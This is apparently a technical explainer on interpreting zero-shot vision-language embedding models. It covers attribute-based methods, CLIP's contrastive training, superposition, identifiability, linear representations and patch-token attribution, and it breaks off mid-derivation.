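# Interpretability of zero-shot vision-language embedding models

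## How can a model recognise a category it has no labelled examples of?

A zero-shot vision-language embedding model converts images and phrases into vectors of numbers, called embeddings, and labels an image with the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and Google's SigLIP are well-known examples. To sort animal photographs, a user types in the animals' names, and the model gives each name a score for each photograph. The method is called "zero-shot" because the user supplies no labelled photographs. Interpretability researchers try to find out what produced a score, such as whether "zebra" scored highest because of the stripes or because of the dry grass behind the animal.

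Zero-shot recognition is more than a decade older than CLIP, and the early models' decisions were much easier to interpret.

### Classes as lists of attributes

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used descriptions in place of labelled pictures, because the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object and people had collected labelled pictures of very few. They described each class by listing which attributes it has and lacks. An attribute is a property that people name and use to describe classes, such as "has stripes" or "lives in water". For their experiments, they took an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 animals, and gathered over 30,000 photographs of those animals.

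Their method, direct attribute prediction (DAP), has two steps. The first trains one classifier per attribute on the seen classes, those with labelled images. Nobody has to mark up single photographs, because every picture of a zebra inherits the zebra's list. The second step takes a new image, runs all the attribute classifiers on it, and picks the class whose list fits best, which can be an unseen class with a list and no pictures. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, write the rule as

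class(x) = the c that maximises ∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ)

Here p(aₘᶜ | x) is the probability, given image x, that attribute m has the value listed for class c. The divisor p(aₘᶜ) is how common that value is among the training classes, so a match on a rare value counts for more.

In an example with three animals and four attributes, the classifiers give a photograph probabilities of 0.9 for stripes, 0.7 for hooves, 0.2 for claws and 0.1 for "lives in water". If all attribute values are equally common, the divisors are the same for every class and don't affect the comparison.

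| | Stripes | Hooves | Claws | Lives in water | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes | yes | no | no | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.454 |
| Tiger | yes | no | yes | no | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.049 |
| Otter | no | no | yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0006 |

Zebra scores highest by a wide margin. If tall grass hides the feet and the hoof probability drops to 0.1, the zebra's product falls to 0.065, the tiger's rises to 0.146, and the program answers "tiger". Anyone can find the fault by reading along the row, because the intermediate values have English names, but the row doesn't show which pixels changed the hoof classifier's output.

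Akata, Perronnin and colleagues describe several weaknesses of DAP in *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that attributes are independent, which is generally false (hooved animals rarely have claws). The attribute classifiers are also trained without regard to the final task, so they may predict attributes well but still distinguish classes poorly. Attribute lists also cost money and contain human errors.

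### One score for image and description

Akata and colleagues replaced the two steps with a single number for how well an image and a class description fit together:

F = φ(x)ᵀ W a

φ(x) is the image embedding, a column of D numbers that a vision network computes from image x, and ᵀ turns that column into a row. The class's attribute list, a, is a column of E numbers. W is a D × E table of weights, the only part this method learns. With the 2,048-number image embeddings that Xian and colleagues used and 85 attributes, W holds 174,080 weights. Training adjusts them until the correct class outscores the wrong ones on the seen classes. For a new image, the program computes F for every candidate class and picks the one with the highest score.

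There are two ways to read the formula. Multiplying from the left gives φ(x)ᵀW, a row of attribute strengths that the program compares with each list. If the strengths for the zebra photograph are again 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the lists use 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", zebra scores 1.6, tiger 1.1 and otter 0.3. Multiplying from the right gives Wa, a vector with as many entries as the image embedding. When a is the list for zebra, Wa is a zebra classifier built from a description alone.

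The scores also depend on how "no" is coded. With 0, an attribute that a class lacks adds nothing to its score. With −1, the attribute lowers the score whenever the image seems to show it. The three scores then become 1.3, 0.3 and −1.3, which doubles the zebra's lead over the tiger. Akata and colleagues point out that such choices build in assumptions about whether lacking the same attribute makes two classes alike.

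The single score was more accurate than DAP on a test with ten unseen animal classes, where Xian and colleagues measured 62.5% for attribute label embedding (ALE), the single-score method of Akata and colleagues, and 46.1% for DAP. But the single score is somewhat harder to interpret, because training optimises W to rank classes correctly and doesn't require the "hooves" strength to match whether the image shows hooves.

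Other researchers made the link between images and descriptions non-linear. *DeViSE*, by Frome, Corrado and colleagues (2013), described each class by a word vector instead of a hand-made list of attributes. A small language model had learned these vectors by predicting neighbouring words in 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the nearest terms to "tiger shark" were mostly other sharks. A linear layer maps image embeddings into the word space, but Frome and colleagues then retrained the deep vision network beneath it against the word vectors, so the whole path from pixels to words is non-linear. Their loss pushed the right label's score above those of wrong labels by a fixed margin. Accuracy was about half as high when they only pulled each image towards its label's vector, presumably because that loss does not penalise a wrong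 label that lies even closer.

Zhang, Xiang and Gong (2016), in *Learning a Deep Embedding Model for Zero-Shot Learning*, put the non-linearity on the description's side and reversed the direction. Their network sends the class description into the space of image embeddings:

g(a) = ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁ a))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the predicted class is the one whose g(a) lies nearest to φ(x). The model maps descriptions into the image feature space, rather than images into attribute space, because of hubness, the tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few points to be the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Regression with a penalty on large weights shrinks its predictions towards zero. If the predictions are images in attribute space, they bunch up around the origin, and the class descriptions near the origin become the nearest match for far too many of them.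 Shrinking the descriptions instead does not make the problem worse. However, the two ReLU steps make the effect of "stripes" on the score depend on the other attributes on the list, so the link between attribute and visual feature is harder to trace.

### Testing on seen and unseen classes together

All these methods depend on keeping seen and unseen classes separate, but for years they were not fully separated. The vision networks that supplied the image embeddings had usually been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by object category. Xian and colleagues found that six of the ten "unseen" animals in the standard test on the original animal photographs, including the leopard and the giant panda, were among the 1,000 ImageNet categories used in that training. They chose ten new test animals from outside those categories, and DAP's accuracy fell from 57.1% on the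 old set to 44.1% on the new one.

There was a second problem with the usual test, which offered only unseen classes as answers. A camera in a forest gets no such hint. The generalized zero-shot test allows every class, seen or unseen, as an answer for every image. It yields two accuracies: S on images of seen classes and U on images of unseen ones. Xian and colleagues combine them in the harmonic mean,

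H = 2SU / (S + U)

which stays low unless both numbers are high. For ALE, S is 81.8% and U is 14.0%, so H = 2 × 81.8 × 14.0 / 95.8 = 23.9%. An ordinary average would give a flattering 47.9%. Their results on Animals with Attributes 2, a newer photograph set with the same 50 animals and 85 attributes, were as follows (DeViSE ran here with attribute lists in place of word vectors):

| Method | Accuracy when only unseen classes are allowed | S | U | H |
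|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 46.1% | 84.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ALE | 62.5% | 81.8% | 14.0% | 23.9% |
| DeViSE | 59.7% | 74.7% | 17.1% | 27.8% |

DAP's classifiers sorted nearly half of the unseen animals correctly, but got none right once the seen animals were also available as answers. Frome and colleagues had already found the same problem with DeViSE. On 1,589 unseen labels close to its training categories, its first guess was right 6.0% of the time, but only 0.8% when it could also choose the training labels. The scores were heavily biased towards classes with training images. So a readable list of attributes and a decent score on the easier test did not mean that the method had tied the attributes to the right things in the image.

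### Learning from captions

CLIP does not need the attribute list. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet, and trained two networks from scratch. One network takes images and the other takes text, and a final linear layer on each produces vectors with the same number of entries. A model of this design is called a dual encoder. CLIP then scales every vector to length 1. The image-text score is the dot product of an image vector and a text vector, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The score is higher when the two vectors point in more similar directions.

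Training is a matching game. From a batch of N images and their N captions, the program computes all N × N scores. Only N of these belong to real pairs. Write uᵢ for the embedding of image i, vⱼ for that of caption j, and s for a scale factor that the model also learns. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(s uᵢ·vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s uᵢ·vⱼ) ]

The loss for an image is small when its own caption scores far above the other captions in the batch. A second loss compares each caption with all the images in the same way, and training lowers the average of the two losses. Researchers call this contrastive training. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step involved over a billion scores, nearly all of them for mismatched pairs.

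Radford and colleagues first tried to make the model predict the caption word by word. That network learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted which words the caption contained, regardless of order. Training the baseline to match images with whole captions instead made it another four times more efficient, so they chose that method. This choice affects interpretability because the loss rewards whatever distinguishes one caption from thousands of others, whether or not people have a word for it.

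To classify a photograph, the user puts each candidate name into a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra", and the text encoder embeds the phrases. In a toy example with two numbers per vector, suppose the photograph's embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the phrase embeddings are (0.8, 0.6) for zebra, (0.96, 0.28) for tiger and (1, 0) for otter.

- Zebra: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- Tiger: 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.80
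- Otter: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

The label is "zebra". To get percentages, the program multiplies the scores by s, takes exponentials and divides each by their sum. With s = 10, that gives 81% for zebra, 16% for tiger and 2% for otter. These percentages only compare the listed candidates. Without "zebra" in the list, the program labels the same photograph "tiger" at 88%, though its image-text score with "tiger" has not changed.

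Radford and colleagues describe CLIP's text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier from a description of the category. This is close to the compatibility score of Akata and colleagues, in which multiplying a learned matrix by a category's attribute vector also gives the weights of a linear classifier. However, each entry in an attribute vector stands for a named property, such as stripes, while the individual coordinates of a text embedding have no names.

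"Zero-shot" has also shifted in meaning. Radford and colleagues use the term more broadly than the earlier literature, for datasets the model did not train on. They built their training collection by searching for text containing any of 500,000 queries, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, so CLIP almost certainly trained on many images of zebras with the word "zebra" beside them. Such a collection has no list of seen and unseen classes, so the harmonic mean of seen-class and unseen-class accuracy cannot be computed. CLIP can recognise a category without examples labelled for the task partly because the category is not new to it.

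CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly, matching a well-known network trained on the 1.28 million labelled examples. The earlier method that Radford and colleagues compared it with had reached 11.5%. CLIP was weak at counting objects, classifying satellite images and finding tumours in tissue. Its accuracy also depended on how the labels were worded. The word "crane" alone, for example, could mean a bird or a machine. Using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the label alone added 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, and averaging the text embeddings from 80 different templates added another 3.5. Any explanation of a CLIP decision therefore applies to an image together with a particular wording.

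Radford and colleagues also trained ordinary linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings, using labelled examples. On most datasets, these beat the classifiers made from phrases by 10 to 25 percentage points. The image embeddings evidently contain category information that the phrases do not capture.

### The encoders in use in late 2026

*When Does Sharing Work?* (2026), a November paper on extending one encoder to video and sound, describes contrastive training of dual encoders as the dominant way to learn general-purpose visual representations. The main change to the loss came with SigLIP, which classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or mismatch, so the loss no longer compares each score with the whole batch. Its successor appeared in 2025, and *SigLIP 2* reports that the new models outperform the old ones at every size in zero-shot classification and are better at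 locating things within an image. In *CLIP → SigLIP 2*, taught at Georgia Tech this September, Xia and Liu (2026) used CLIP as the founding example and SigLIP 2 as the frontier one. NVIDIA's *siglip v2* (2026) packages the model for commercial image search in warehouses and transport. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *TIPSv2* that their newer encoder generally matches or outperforms other recent vision encoders across 20 datasets.

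Yet the 2021 CLIP is still in use. In May 2026 Hugging Face, a public repository of models, showed 33 million downloads for one of the larger original versions. In late April it had listed 28.8 million for the same model and 2.44 million for a version of CLIP for fashion. Friedman (2026) explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the figure counts requests for certain files over the previous 30 days, including automated ones, so it measures activity among developers, not the number of users. Even with a large allowance for that, a method that explains only the original CLIP explains a model that many people still run.

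### Concepts, faithful explanations and ablation

A visual feature is a measurable property of an image as the model represents it, such as a direction in the embedding space along which striped images lie further out than others. A concept is any property that a person can understand and name. Concepts include attributes, objects, scenes and styles. DAP started from concepts and trained a detector for each. Concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that compute the class from scores for named concepts, have since revived that design. CLIP learns its features first, and researchers then have to find out which concepts, if any, those features match.

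An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the model's output depended on. Sounding plausible is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. "It chose zebra because of the stripes" sounds right to anyone who knows zebras, but a particular model may have responded to the grassland instead.

One way to check is ablation, which means removing a feature or replacing it with an average value to see what changes. In the toy example, suppose someone suspects that the label depended on the second number of the image embedding. Setting that number to zero changes the photograph's vector from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0). The scores become 0.48 for zebra, 0.58 for tiger and 0.60 for otter, so the label changes to "otter". (Scaling the vector back to length 1 would multiply all three scores by the same factor, so their order would not change.) The decision therefore seems to have depended on that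 number. But if the number's average over many photographs is 0.5, and the researcher uses that instead of zero, the scores are 0.78, 0.72 and 0.60, and the label remains "zebra". Zero may be a value that no real photograph produces, in which case the first test measured the model's response to an input that would never occur in practice.

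## Why is it hard to tell which visual features stand for which attributes?

The score of Akata and colleagues, φ(x)ᵀWa, is the easiest case, because it splits exactly into parts. It is a sum over every visual feature i and every attribute j:

F = Σᵢ Σⱼ φᵢ Wᵢⱼ aⱼ

The term φᵢWᵢⱼaⱼ is the contribution of feature i through attribute j. Suppose an image has two features, φ = (0.9, 0.4), and the class has both of two attributes, stripes and hooves, so a = (1, 1). If the learned weights are 1.0 and 0.2 for feature 1, and 0.1 and 0.8 for feature 2, the score breaks down like this:

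| | Through "stripes" | Through "hooves" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 1.08 |
| Feature 2 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Total | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.44 |

Nothing is left over. Removing feature 2 lowers the score by exactly 0.36, whatever the value of feature 1.

The table still doesn't show what feature 1 represents, because the feature is an output of a deep vision network and is identified only by its position in a list. To learn that it responds to stripes, someone has to study the network that computes it.

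The weights may also be arbitrary. If features 1 and 2 have the same value in every training image, the training scores depend only on the sum of their weights. For "stripes" that sum is 1.1, and weights of 1.0 and 0.1 fit the data as well as 0.1 and 1.0, so either feature could appear to be the stripe detector. Real features are rarely identical, but the more closely they are correlated, the less the data determine how the weight is divided between them.

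### Non-linear layers

Deep networks are built from units that add up their inputs and then bend the result. A simple one is

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Let x₁ be the evidence for stripes and x₂ the evidence for hooves. When both are 1, h is 1. Setting either input to 0 reduces h to 0, so each input appears to contribute 1. These contributions sum to 2, even though h was only 1.

If the inputs are added one at a time, the credit each feature gets depends on the order. Starting from (0, 0), adding stripes changes nothing and adding hooves then adds 1, so hooves get all the credit. In the opposite order, stripes get it all. A researcher can adopt a rule for dividing the credit, such as averaging over both orders, but the rule is then part of the explanation.

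Testing small changes can also mislead. At (1, 0), h is 0. Raising x₂ to 0.1 raises h to 0.1, while lowering x₁ to 0.9 leaves h at 0. Someone who tested only that reduction would conclude that stripes are irrelevant, even though the hooves would have no effect without them.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. If a unit computes max(x₁, x₂) and both inputs are 1, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) report in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* that CLIP has a good deal of redundancy, with many neurons (single units, read just after their non-linear step) encoding the same concept. When they replaced the activations of all the neurons in one late layer with average values, the model still classified 52.3% of ImageNet's test images correctly. They then averaged out only the part of those neurons' influence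 that reaches the output through later attention heads, the units that move information between parts of the image, and accuracy fell to 29.6%. The smaller intervention did more damage because of what they call self-repair, in which later layers make up for some of the loss when the neurons themselves change. An ablation can therefore understate what a component normally does.

### Rotated axes

In its last step, CLIP computes the image-text score as a dot product, which splits into one contribution per coordinate. For example, if the image embedding is v = (1, 0) and the text embedding is t = (0.8, 0.6), the coordinates contribute 0.8 and 0, giving a score of 0.8. The match appears to depend entirely on the first coordinate.

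Now rotate both vectors by 45 degrees. The image embedding becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the text embedding (0.14, 0.99). The score is still 0.8, but the contributions are 0.1 and 0.7. For any rotation R,

(Rv)·(Rt) = vᵀRᵀRt = v·t

because RᵀR is the identity matrix. As Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out, the contrastive loss depends only on these dot products, so rotating all the embeddings together changes neither the loss nor any similarity. Training on the loss alone gives no reason for "stripes" to lie along one coordinate.

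Gupta and colleagues also compared separately trained image-text models, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA. After they subtracted the average embedding, a single orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) brought one model's image embeddings close to the other's. The same map also brought the two models' text embeddings much closer together, although they had fitted it only on images, and image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space. The models had learned similar arrangements of images and phrases but on different axes, so coordinate 17 in one model need not correspond to coordinate 17 in the other.

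A better choice of axes may make an embedding easier to interpret. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a rotation that lets a few large coordinates reconstruct each embedding. The program subtracts the average embedding, rotates the result, keeps the k largest coordinates, sets the rest to zero and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation to reduce the reconstruction error. After rotation, coordinate 347 was highest for pictures of caught fish and people fishing, and the nearest word in the vocabulary was "lure". In a user study on embeddings from CoCa, a related model, participants preferred the resulting lists of concepts to those from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an embedding using a larger set of learned directions. The choice of axes therefore probably explains some of the difficulty in reading embeddings. But any rotation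 would give the same image-text score, and this one was chosen using the added requirement that only a few coordinates be large.

The rotation argument does not apply to neurons inside the encoder, because their non-linear step acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, for example, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The choice of axes therefore affects the result, so we might expect each neuron to have its own meaning.

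### More features than neurons

Visual features often don't correspond to single attributes. Gandelsman and colleagues described each neuron's influence on CLIP's output with a short list of phrases, and the lists tended to mix unrelated things, such as ships and cars. For neuron 2914 in one layer, the list included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. The researchers used such overlaps to generate images containing objects associated with the wrong class, and CLIP often misclassified these images.

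Polysemanticity is the term for one neuron representing several unrelated concepts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes it from superposition, in which a set of activations represents more features than it has dimensions. Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

- Stripes: (1, 0)
- Hooves: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Claws: (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's reading is the dot product of the embedding with that feature's direction, with negative results replaced by zero. An image with only stripes has the embedding (1, 0), and the readings are correctly 1, 0 and 0. An image with stripes and hooves has the embedding (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features appear but at half strength. With all three features, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme works well only if few features are present at once. The first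 coordinate also responds to all three features, and no rotation can give each of them its own axis in two dimensions.

The idea of superposition comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied small networks that had to store more features than they had neurons. According to *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model* (2024), each neuron came to respond to several features, depending on the features' importance and rarity. *Toy Models of Superposition* presents it as fairly certain that superposition also occurs in real networks, but as much less certain that the exact geometry found in the small ones does.

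A high-dimensional space can hold far more features if their directions only have to be nearly perpendicular. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, note that the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that the features interfere little as long as few are active together.

Evidence for superposition in CLIP is easy to overstate. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) reports a CLIP neuron that responds strongly to circles and squares but weakly to triangles and blue objects, and calls this superposition. By the definitions in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, it only shows polysemanticity, which means that one neuron responds to several features. Superposition requires more features than neurons, but badly chosen axes could produce a polysemantic neuron even if there were no more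 features than neurons. Kubaty and colleagues suspect that badly chosen axes explain much of the entanglement in these embeddings. Their user study gives that view some support, though people's preference for a list of concepts doesn't show how many features the embedding holds.

### Attributes that always occur together

Even a network with unlimited room cannot learn a distinction that its training data never show. The linear version of the method of Zhang and colleagues, which predicts image embeddings from attribute lists, makes this easy to see. Without the ReLU steps, the best weights are

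W = BAᵀ(AAᵀ + λI)⁻¹

A holds the attribute lists, B holds the image embeddings, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. If "striped" and "lives on grassland" have the same value for every training class, two rows of A are identical and AAᵀ has no inverse. Infinitely many weightings then fit equally well without the penalty, but with it the formula always splits the weight evenly between the two attributes. For a single training example in which both attributes and one visual feature equal 1, a λ of 0.1 gives each attribute a weight of 0.48. Because the penalty causes this even split, the equal weights in W are not evidence that stripes and grassland matter equally to that feature.

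CLIP's captions pose the same problem on a larger scale. If nearly every photograph captioned "zebra" shows both stripes and dry grass, a direction that responds to either one, or to any mixture, helps match photographs to captions. A photograph of a zebra in a snowy zoo would distinguish these possibilities, but the training data may contain very few.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare learning features to building a vocabulary. Somebody who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might need only one word, "sidewalktree". The word becomes awkward once a tree appears alone, because describing it takes "sidewalktree" plus a second word for "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are then more efficient. If the two always appear together, no analysis of the data can separate them.

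### Hidden factors and what captions add

Perfectly correlated attributes are an extreme case, and one might hope that factors which vary independently can always be told apart. In general they can't. Suppose two independent factors, size s and brightness b, each follow a standard normal distribution, and some unknown process turns them into pictures. Define two new factors:

p = (s + b)/√2

q = (s − b)/√2

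The mixtures p and q are also independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. A process that starts from p and q, converts them back to size s and brightness b, and then draws the picture produces the same collection of pictures. We therefore can't tell from the pictures whether the "real" factors are size and brightness or the two mixtures.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem extends beyond the normal distribution. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to mix all of them completely without changing their distribution. An algorithm given only the pictures must therefore rely on assumptions about the model and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods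 meant to separate factors. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Mathematicians call factors "identifiable" if the data determine them, apart from harmless changes such as their order.

A representation can predict well even when its variables mix several factors, so the mixing is easy to miss. *DSReg* (2026) gives the example of a representation whose variables each combine an object's position with the lighting. This representation predicts the scene as well as one that separates the two, but a controller that changes one variable both moves the object and alters the lighting. Similarly, ablating one coordinate of a mixed representation removes a bit of several properties.

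*Embrace the Gap* (2022) lists auxiliary variables and the order of events in time as extra information that can make factors identifiable again. CLIP also has extra information, since every image comes with a caption. *Aligned, yet distinct* (Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2026) reviews how contrastive training can, under suitable assumptions, separate what image and caption share from what belongs to only one of them. A photograph and its caption may share the kind of animal and the number of animals, while the graininess appears only in the photograph. The shared information is identifiable as a block, but the individual factors within it are not. The learned embedding may be any invertible function of animal and number, so each coordinate may still mix the two.

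The mathematical results also rely on assumptions that real captions can violate. Vo and colleagues assume that the shared factors are exactly the same in both modalities, and that smooth, reversible processes generate the images and the texts. But a caption such as "animals at a waterhole" omits both the species and the number of animals. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) proves that even individual factors can be recovered under further assumptions, in a setting where different groups of modalities share different factors. An ordinary collection of web images and captions may not meet these conditions. Dhimoïla and colleagues note that, in practice, sparse autoencoders often learn substantially different sets of directions when training starts from a different random seed.

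### The linear representation hypothesis

Most methods for reading embeddings get around these obstacles with one large assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an embedding is approximately a weighted sum of directions, each of which stands for a concept:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here aᵢ is the direction for concept i, and zᵢ(x) is its concept activation, which measures how strongly the concept is present in the embedding of x. There may be many more directions than dimensions, but only a few activations are above zero for any one input. If the hypothesis is true, the rotation problem becomes manageable, because rotating the embedding rotates all the directions with it and leaves the activations unchanged.

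Peng and colleagues worked out when such a decomposition is unique. They assume that every input needs at most K concepts, that sparse combinations of directions remain distinguishable, and that the inputs cover the combinations of concepts richly enough. Under these assumptions, no other set of directions can describe all the embeddings exactly with fewer than K concepts per input, and a set with fewer directions needs at least 2K concepts for some inputs. The result can't prove the hypothesis because it assumes it. Their experiments support the theory but used text embeddings rather than images.

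"Linear" covers claims of different strength, which Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, separate:

- **Linear separability:** a flat boundary divides the embeddings of clean rooms from those of dirty rooms.
- **Directional linearity:** making anything dirty moves its embedding in the same direction, though perhaps by different amounts.
- **Additive linearity:** it moves every embedding in the same direction and by the same amount.

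The additive version is the strictest, and image encoders only partly satisfy it. Under it, an embedding is the sum of one vector per concept value, so 30 vectors would account for all 1,000 combinations of ten shapes, ten colours and ten backgrounds. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) tested this in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. Across CLIP, SigLIP and DINO (a family of encoders trained on images without captions), such sums explained about 40–60% of the variation, against 12–42% for a random baseline. They measured only the part of the embedding that classifiers for those concepts use, so the share of the whole embedding could be lower. Models that fitted the pattern better were also better at recognising concepts in combinations left out of the classifiers' training.

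Uselis and colleagues also give a reason to expect this structure. For two-valued concepts, they proved that if linear classifiers trained on some combinations work on all of them, and give the same probabilities whichever valid subset they were trained on, then the embeddings must be sums of this kind and changes in different concepts must point in perpendicular directions. The average similarity between directions for different concepts, where 0 means perpendicular, was about 0.1 in the pretrained models and 0.32 in an untrained one. Even a perfect sum wouldn't record which colour belongs to which object.

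The direction that represents a change in one visual setting often doesn't represent the same change in another. Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 vision encoders on ten kinds of change, including a change from two to three. They paired each image of a handwritten 2 with a similar image of a 3, subtracted one embedding from the other, and checked whether the differences pointed the same way. They did the same for raised fingers, dots and spheres. A consistent direction was detectable within a single setting in 99.1% of cases, but a direction found in one setting carried over detectably to another in only 52.2%. The researchers call this fragmented linearity. An encoder may have one direction for "one more finger" and an unrelated one for "the next digit", with nothing that stands for "three" in general.

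How well a direction carried over depended on the concept. The change from dog to horse carried over in 99.3% of cases, but the change from dry to wet did so in only 18.3%. CLIP did much better than an encoder trained on labelled categories. For the step from two to three, all 12 of CLIP's comparisons between settings were above chance, compared with 4 of the other encoder's 12. But CLIP's similarities between settings, though above chance, were only 0.08–0.29, compared with 0.51–0.74 within a setting, so a direction learned from pictures of fingers is a poor guide to pictures of dots.

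Researchers often support the hypothesis with a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from the embeddings. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that an accurate probe is weaker evidence than it seems. In the paper's simulation, a probe could recover the hidden factors almost perfectly from a random, untrained network once the network had about 100 units. With enough arbitrary non-linear features, some weighted sum of them will match nearly any smooth target.

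Their alternative is to also predict the embedding from the known factors and measure how much of its variation they explain. On drawn scenes with 12 known positions of people and animals, a probe on DINOv3 recovered the positions with an R² of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The positions explained only 18% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 2% for an untrained copy of the model. On photographs of faces, the annotated attributes explained 19% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings, which is 28% of the most that this number of factors could explain linearly. Most of the variation is therefore not explained linearly by those attributes. This isn't a defect in the encoder, because a general-purpose encoder should represent much more than the attributes on a researcher's list.

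Under the hypothesis, the directions should also match concepts that a person would recognise. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the usual mathematical requirements don't guarantee this. A set of directions can outnumber the dimensions, be nearly perpendicular and be sparsely used, yet still match nothing that anyone has a word for. They also cite work on concepts that no flat boundary separates, that take up several dimensions each, or that interact with one another. Looking for a single direction per attribute is the wrong approach for such concepts.

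## Which parts of the image and the caption produced the match?

An image-text score is one number for a whole image and a whole caption. Input attribution divides that number among the parts of the image and the caption. The image parts are usually patches, the squares into which many vision networks cut an image before processing it. The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP uses 49 patches, and ViT-B/16 uses 196. The caption parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

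### Heat maps

The usual attribution is a heat map, which colours each patch by its share of the score. Many heat maps rely on gradients, which measure how fast the score changes when one number inside the network changes slightly. Grad-CAM, a common method, multiplies the numbers that represent a patch by their gradients and adds up the products. If a patch has the values 0.5 and 2.0, with gradients of 0.4 and 0.1, its share is 0.5 × 0.4 + 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.4.

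Other heat maps use attention weights, which control how much information from each patch flows into the image embedding. The two kinds are closely related. An attention layer outputs a weighted sum of patch features, o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, so the gradient for a weight is

∂s/∂aᵢ = (∂s/∂o)·vᵢ

The right-hand side is the patch's features multiplied by gradients, so both calculations give the same number. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (Cui and Fan, 2026) uses this identity to show that Grad-ECLIP, a well-known heat map method for CLIP, is an attention method in another form. Cui and Fan also object that Grad-ECLIP merges a layer's attention heads into one before computing the map, so the map describes an altered model.

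Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models*, compared each patch's final CLIP vector with the text embedding and found that patches of plain background scored higher than patches showing objects. They suggest that the network uses empty patches to store information from elsewhere in the image. A patch's position is therefore a poor guide to what its final vector contains.

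Even a perfect heat map gives each patch only one number for the entire caption, so it can't show which words each patch matched. If the caption is "zebra on grass" and the patches over the animal are bright, they may have matched "zebra", "grass" or both. A new map for "zebra" alone doesn't resolve this, because it explains the score of a different caption.

### A table of patches and words

*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among pairs of one image patch and one caption token. The score is f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the embedding of image x and g(y) is the embedding of caption y. The method also needs two uninformative references. The paper uses a black image, r, and a text, q, made of padding tokens, the filler that brings short captions up to a fixed length.

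Start with the image encoder and move in a straight line from the black image to the real one. At every point on the way, the encoder's Jacobian lists how fast each output number changes with each input number. Adding up these changes gives the total change in the embedding:

f(x) − f(r) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

Each term in the sum is a vector, the contribution of input number i. Adding the vectors for all the numbers in one patch gives a single vector per patch, p₁, p₂ and so on. The same procedure on the text side splits g(y) − g(q) into one vector per token, w₁, w₂ and so on. Multiplying the two sums gives

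[f(x) − f(r)]·[g(y) − g(q)] = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ·wⱼ

The table's entry for patch i and token j is pᵢ·wⱼ. Multiplying out the left-hand side shows exactly what all the entries add up to:

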